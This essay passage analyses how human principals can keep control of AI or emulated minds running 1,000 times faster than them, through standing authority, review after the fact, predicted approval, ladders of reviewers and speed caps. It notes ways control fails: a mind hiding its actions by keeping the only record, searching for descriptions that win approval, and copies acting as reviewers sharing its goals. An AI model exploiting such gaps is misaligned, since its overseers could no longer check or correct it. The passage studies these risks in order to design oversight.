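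Standing authority needs an expiry date, which is hard to choose at high speed. At a speedup of 1,000, permission for a calendar year lasts a thousand subjective years, while permission for a subjective year expires after 8.8 hours, and the mind must then return to the committee. A calendar week, or 19 subjective years, might be a tolerable compromise for minor decisions. Withdrawing permission also has to be quicker than granting it. If withdrawal took a one-day meeting, the mind could keep using the permission for another 2.7 subjective years. It would be safer to let any one member suspend the permission immediately and require the full committee to restore it.

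*Barings, Boeing, and Bots*, a 2026 essay, argues that whether it is wise to delegate work to an AI agent depends partly on the task and the controls. Barings was a London bank that collapsed in 1995 after a trader in Singapore hid losses of more than £800 million. He ran both the trading and the office that recorded the trades. A fast mind that kept the only record of how it used its authority would have the same opportunity to hide what it had done. The people it answers to need a record it can't edit, such as a bank's own list of payments.

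### Acting first and hearing the objections later

The mind can also go ahead with steps that people can undo and let the principals review them afterwards. Suppose nine of the twelve monthly plans are reversible. The mind then waits for only three answers, so the job again takes 3.4 days. This time the committee still examines all twelve plans, but it can't stop the nine reversible ones before they start.

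At one plan a day, the committee finishes its reviews more than a week after the mind has finished the work. If the committee finds on the ninth day that the plan for the third month was wrong, the mind can redo everything from that month on in 7.3 hours, but other people may need much longer to redo their part. By the ninth day a contractor may have hired staff or a tenant may have signed a lease, making a step harder to reverse than it was on the first day. So the principals need to work out how long each step will stay reversible and, where possible, extend that time, for example by holding payments until after the review.

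The table shows the effect of each remedy on its own for the twelve-question job at a speedup of 1,000. The figures are calculated from the assumptions above, and nobody has measured them.

| Remedy | Whole job | Effective speedup | What the principals give up |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 12.4 days | 29.5 | Nothing |
| Committee on call at all hours | 5.1 days | 71 | Their nights |
| One official answers within an hour | 21 hours | 422 | Discussion |
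| Half the questions decided beforehand | 6.4 days | 57 | Knowledge of what happens in between |
| Questions sent three at a time | 4.4 days | 84 | Monthly checks |
| Standing authority for nine questions | 3.4 days | 108 | Those nine decisions |
| Nine reversible plans reviewed afterwards | 3.4 days | 108 | The power to stop them in advance |

If the official on duty answered within an hour and standing authority covered nine of the questions, the job would take just under 12 hours, an effective speedup of 745.

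### Predicting the answer instead of asking

A mind that could predict every answer would never have to wait. Christiano's *approval-directed agent* is a version of this idea. In his example, a machine called Arthur works for a human called Hugh. Before each action, Arthur estimates how highly Hugh would rate each option if he considered it at length, and takes the one with the highest expected rating. A *goal-directed* agent would instead choose the action it expected to have the best outcome. In a chess game, a goal-directed Arthur would play the strongest move it could find, while an approval-directed Arthur would play the move Hugh would think strongest after long study, even if it could find a stronger one whose merit Hugh wouldn't recognise.

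*Recent AI safety work* explains that Arthur only has to predict what Hugh would approve of, and can do this without a copy of Hugh's brain, much as a goal-directed machine can predict the results of its actions without simulating the whole world. The method could therefore work for ordinary humans, and it runs at the machine's speed. If a mind running at 1,000 times human speed can predict the result of a one-day meeting in one subjective hour, it has its prediction in 3.6 seconds of real time.

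The ratings have to reflect how bad a mistake would be. In Christiano's example, Arthur must decide whether to drive across a bridge that has a 1% chance of collapsing, and he believes Hugh knows whether it will. If Hugh always rates the best option 1 and every other option 0, Arthur will cross, because crossing is 99% likely to be the best option. If Hugh would instead rate a safe crossing 1, a slow detour 0.999 and a collapse 0, Arthur will take the detour, because crossing has an expected rating of only 0.99.

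Asking Hugh is also one of Arthur's options. Christiano thinks this would prevent deep misunderstandings, because Hugh would approve of Arthur asking when it was badly confused. But Hugh's ratings of this option are useful only if he knows how long a fast mind would wait for his answer, and he may not. If he pictures a short delay, he will nearly always want to be asked, and Arthur will correctly predict this and wait 2.7 subjective years over a trivial matter.

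The mind predicts least reliably when it has no similar cases to learn from. Suppose it predicts the principals' answer correctly 99% of the time on familiar questions and 70% of the time on new ones, and that three of its twelve questions are new. If it predicts all twelve answers, it has about a 31% chance of getting them all right. If it asks the three new questions and predicts the rest, the chance rises to 91%, and the job takes 3.4 days. But the mind has to recognise which questions are new, and a new question can look familiar.

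The principals could check a sample of the predictions, but they would find errors slowly. At a speedup of 1,000, a mind that faces one decision per subjective week makes 1,000 predictions per calendar week. If the principals check ten of these each week and 1% of the predictions are wrong, they will find their first error after ten weeks on average. By then the mind will have acted on about 100 wrong predictions.

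A fast mind also has a long time to search for options that would earn a high rating. One critic of Christiano's proposal imagined running a simulated Hugh and testing every possible action on him. The search would eventually find an action whose description would persuade Hugh to approve it. Christiano answers that the machine's inner steps should also be approval-directed, so that it searches only in ways Hugh would approve of. He argues that such a machine would not try to exploit Hugh's errors. That seems plausible for a machine built this way from the start, but is much harder to arrange for an emulation, which has a human's motives and can want a particular answer.

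Even a perfect prediction of someone's answer doesn't give you their consent. Suppose an election office could predict every citizen's vote and announced the winner without holding the election. The result would be the same, but the citizens would have lost their chance to object, to listen to the other side and to change their minds at the last moment. If its principals strongly disapproved of anyone deciding for them, an approval-directed mind would predict that they wanted to be asked, and so would ask them. They could also give it standing authority to act on its predictions in some matters, so that it had their permission as well as their probable agreement.

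### Lending the principals a faster brain

If the principals are emulations, they can temporarily move to faster hardware for the meeting, as Hanson suggests on Overcoming Bias. At 1,000 times human speed, a committee experiences a day in 86 seconds. Twelve such meetings take 17 minutes, so the example job would finish in about nine hours without shortening any discussion. Under Hanson's rule that cost rises in proportion to speed, the meetings would need no more total hardware time than at human speed, apart from any overhead from switching.

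These principals would age quickly. In one calendar year of working this way, the mind would complete about 968 subjective years of work, and the committee would spend nearly 32 subjective years in meetings. By then, its members might be strangers to the people they represented.

If brain scanning became possible, human principals could send emulations of themselves to the meetings. Each emulation would start with its original's judgement, but it would be a different person and could give permission only if the human had authorised it to. To stop an emulation's judgement drifting from the original's over 32 years of meetings, the operators could start a new copy from the original scan for each question. Each copy would then have to read the minutes first, because it wouldn't remember the earlier decisions.

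### A ladder of reviewers

The principals could also put reviewers of intermediate speed between the fast mind and themselves. Suppose one reviewer runs at 1,000 times human speed, the next at 100, the next at 10, and the last is an ordinary human. Each spends one day of its own time on a question, settles 90% of what it receives, and passes the other 10% to the next reviewer. The table gives the wait in subjective days for a mind that runs at 1,000 times human speed.

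| Reviewer's speed | Share of questions that arrive | Wait at this step | Added to the average wait |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 100% | 1 day | 1 day |
| 100 | 10% | 10 days | 1 day |
| 10 | 1% | 100 days | 1 day |
| 1 (human) | 0.1% | 1,000 days | 1 day |

The average wait falls from 1,000 subjective days to 4, or less than six minutes by the clock. If the twelve questions in the example were average, the job would take 9.9 hours and the effective speedup would be 884. Over a calendar year of continuous work, the mind would ask about 10,600 questions. Only ten or eleven would reach a human, few enough for most committees to spend a full day on each.

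The average wait depends heavily on what share of its questions each reviewer can settle. If each passed 30% of its questions to the next reviewer instead of 10%, the average wait would be 40 subjective days. Each reviewer is ten times slower than the one before, so it adds little to the average only if it sees no more than a tenth as many questions.

Some questions also wait much longer than the average. A question that goes all the way to a human spends 111 subjective days with the faster reviewers before the 1,000-day wait begins, so the ladder delays answers to the hardest questions. The mind should therefore send a question straight to the humans if it is obviously theirs to answer.

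A more serious objection is that the faster reviewers need oversight too, since they settle 999 questions in every 1,000 without any human seeing them. If each of the three fast reviewers passes on 90% of the questions it receives that humans ought to decide, only 73% of those questions will reach a human. If the reviewers are copies of the mind they are reviewing, they will probably miss the same things it does. And if that mind wants something its principals don't, the copies may want it too.

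Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* describes what AI systems would need before humans could rely on their decisions. The systems would have to share human aims, be competent even at messy, confusing work that is hard to check, and have good judgement where they get little or no feedback about whether they were right. A reviewer running at 1,000 times human speed would often get little feedback, because it might wait years of its own time to learn whether the humans agreed with it.

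The ladder does make oversight easier to arrange. Humans would directly supervise only the reviewer that runs at 10 times human speed. For that reviewer, a one-day answer takes ten days, about as long as many employees wait for a decision. It would supervise the reviewer that runs at 100 times human speed, and so on. Christiano hopes for something similar based on ability instead of speed. He would start with simple machines and simple overseers, then improve both together, with each overseer approving the next. Humans could also examine a few randomly chosen decisions from every level. These checks would come too late for irreversible decisions, which is another reason to send those directly to the humans.

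Sandberg notes that many human institutions already have layers that change at different speeds, with a slow constitution beneath faster laws, policies and fashions. He thinks this lets people oversee the faster layers, and that control fails when a gap opens between one layer and the next. He suggests that such a gap may have contributed to the financial crisis, because regulators didn't understand the new financial products. On this view, the reviewers running at 10 and 100 times human speed are there so that nobody has to supervise a mind a thousand times faster than their own.

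### Why Hanson expects bosses to be fast

Hanson expects leaders in a society of emulations to run faster than their subordinates. A faster emulation can out-think others in a negotiation, and leaders have the most to gain from negotiating well. Speed also helps with coordination, because one very fast manager could do the jobs of a thousand who would otherwise have to keep each other informed. Faster emulations would tend to be richer too, so a fast boss could own much of the firm and would have less reason to neglect the owners' interests. Front-line managers would temporarily run at the boss's speed when they met to report.

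Waiting would hardly be a problem in a firm like this. If the boss runs 1,000 times faster than a subordinate and spends a day of its own time on a question, the subordinate gets the answer in about 86 seconds.

A firm can avoid slow bosses by running them at least as fast as the people they manage. In one of Hanson's examples, a chief executive runs at 21 times the speed of 64 line managers and 256 workers. A critic asked why the firm wouldn't use 16 workers, four line managers and one chief executive, all at 16 times the original speed, since they could do the same work in the same time. Another participant thought the smaller firm would probably be more efficient, because managing people gets disproportionately harder as their number grows.

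Human principals would be slow bosses because their authority comes from owning the mind or being affected by its decisions, not from being good at coordination. Hanson argues for fast bosses, but here the advantages he cites would all belong to the subordinate, which can out-think its principals in an argument, coordinate far more work than they can follow, and perhaps become richer than they are. He also expects the slower party in a meeting to be easier to read and the faster one harder, so the fast mind could read its principals' feelings, as the boss could read employees' feelings in his firms.

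*Control Inversion*, an essay by Anthony Aguirre, compares humans in this position to a chief executive who experiences time at one-fiftieth of the company's rate. It argues that the speed difference, the limited information that reaches the executive and the company's diverging goals together make control "tenuous at best". At that ratio, delay alone would be a serious nuisance but not a fatal one. If a year's worth of work at human speed needed twelve one-day approvals, a company running 50 times faster would still finish it 19 times faster than humans, or 35 times faster if it had standing authority for nine of the approvals. The executive's position would be much weaker if the staff were also cleverer and wanted something else, which is the case that most concerns Aguirre.

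### Slowing the mind down

The last way to reduce the subjective wait is to lower the speedup, which a mind could do for only the most important part of a job. Suppose it spends one subjective month of the example job making the main design decisions at 10 times human speed, and does the other eleven months at 1,000 times. The slow month takes three days on the clock, so the job takes 15.4 days instead of 12.4. During those three days, the principals can check in every evening and see ten subjective days of work rather than nearly three years. Only the mind and its operator have to agree to this, and three more days is a fairly modest addition to a job that already includes twelve days of waiting.

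Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, has called for internationally enforced speed limits on AI and thinks humanity is very unlikely to survive without them. He expects machines that run between 100 and a million times faster than people, to which humans would look more like plants than animals. Critics reply that even a very fast mind has to act through machines and people that move at their usual pace. That constraint reduces the danger from speed, but it doesn't help principals who can't follow what the mind is planning.

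The cost of a speed limit depends on how much a mind consults. The table gives the time for one subjective year of work.

| Speed limit | A mind that never asks | A mind that asks twelve times | How many times longer asking takes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 8.8 hours | 12.4 days | 34 |
| 100 | 3.7 days | 15.7 days | 4.3 |
| 10 | 36.5 days | 48.5 days | 1.3 |

Limiting minds to 100 times human speed instead of 1,000 would add a little over three days to the consulting mind's time, while the mind that never asks would take ten times as long as before. At a limit of 10, asking would add only a third to the time, and an owner who consulted people would no longer fall far behind a rival who didn't. But owners could respond to a speed limit by running a hundred times as many minds, and the minds' principals would then have as many questions to answer as before.

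Sandberg notes that authorities can impose delays on stock markets to hold back high-frequency trading. An exchange can do this because every order passes through it. *How to not build AGI*, a chapter of Aguirre's essay *Keep the Future Human*, describes how AI chips might enforce a limit elsewhere. Each chip could carry a list of the chips it may connect to, which would restrict the size of a cluster. It could also require a new licence after a certain amount of computing, so a regulator could stop a system by withholding the next licence.

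The chapter proposes a cap of 10^20 arithmetic operations per second for any AI system, mainly to prevent superintelligence. The cap is only a rough limit on speed. A common but very uncertain estimate is that matching a human brain takes about 10^15 operations per second. A mind that efficient could run at 100,000 times human speed under this cap, while an emulation that needed 10,000 H100 chips to run at five times human speed would already use about a tenth of the allowance. A rule meant to keep minds slow enough to consult their principals would have to be based on how quickly each one thinks, which is harder to verify than how much computing it uses.

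According to the same chapter, verifying a cap would require cooperation from only a handful of large companies, because so few make the necessary hardware. The United States and China would each have to decide they wanted a cap, then reach an enforceable agreement with other countries. The chapter acknowledges that faster hardware would bring ever smaller clusters under the rule, perhaps even single chips, that better algorithms might require a lower cap, and that there would be objections about privacy. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* also says that the narrow supply chain gives governments leverage, but describes restraint between countries as the hardest to achieve. Countries would be strongly tempted to stay outside an agreement. A country that ran a mind at 1,000 and never consulted anyone could finish the example job 133 times as fast as one that kept to a limit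 of 10 and asked all twelve questions.
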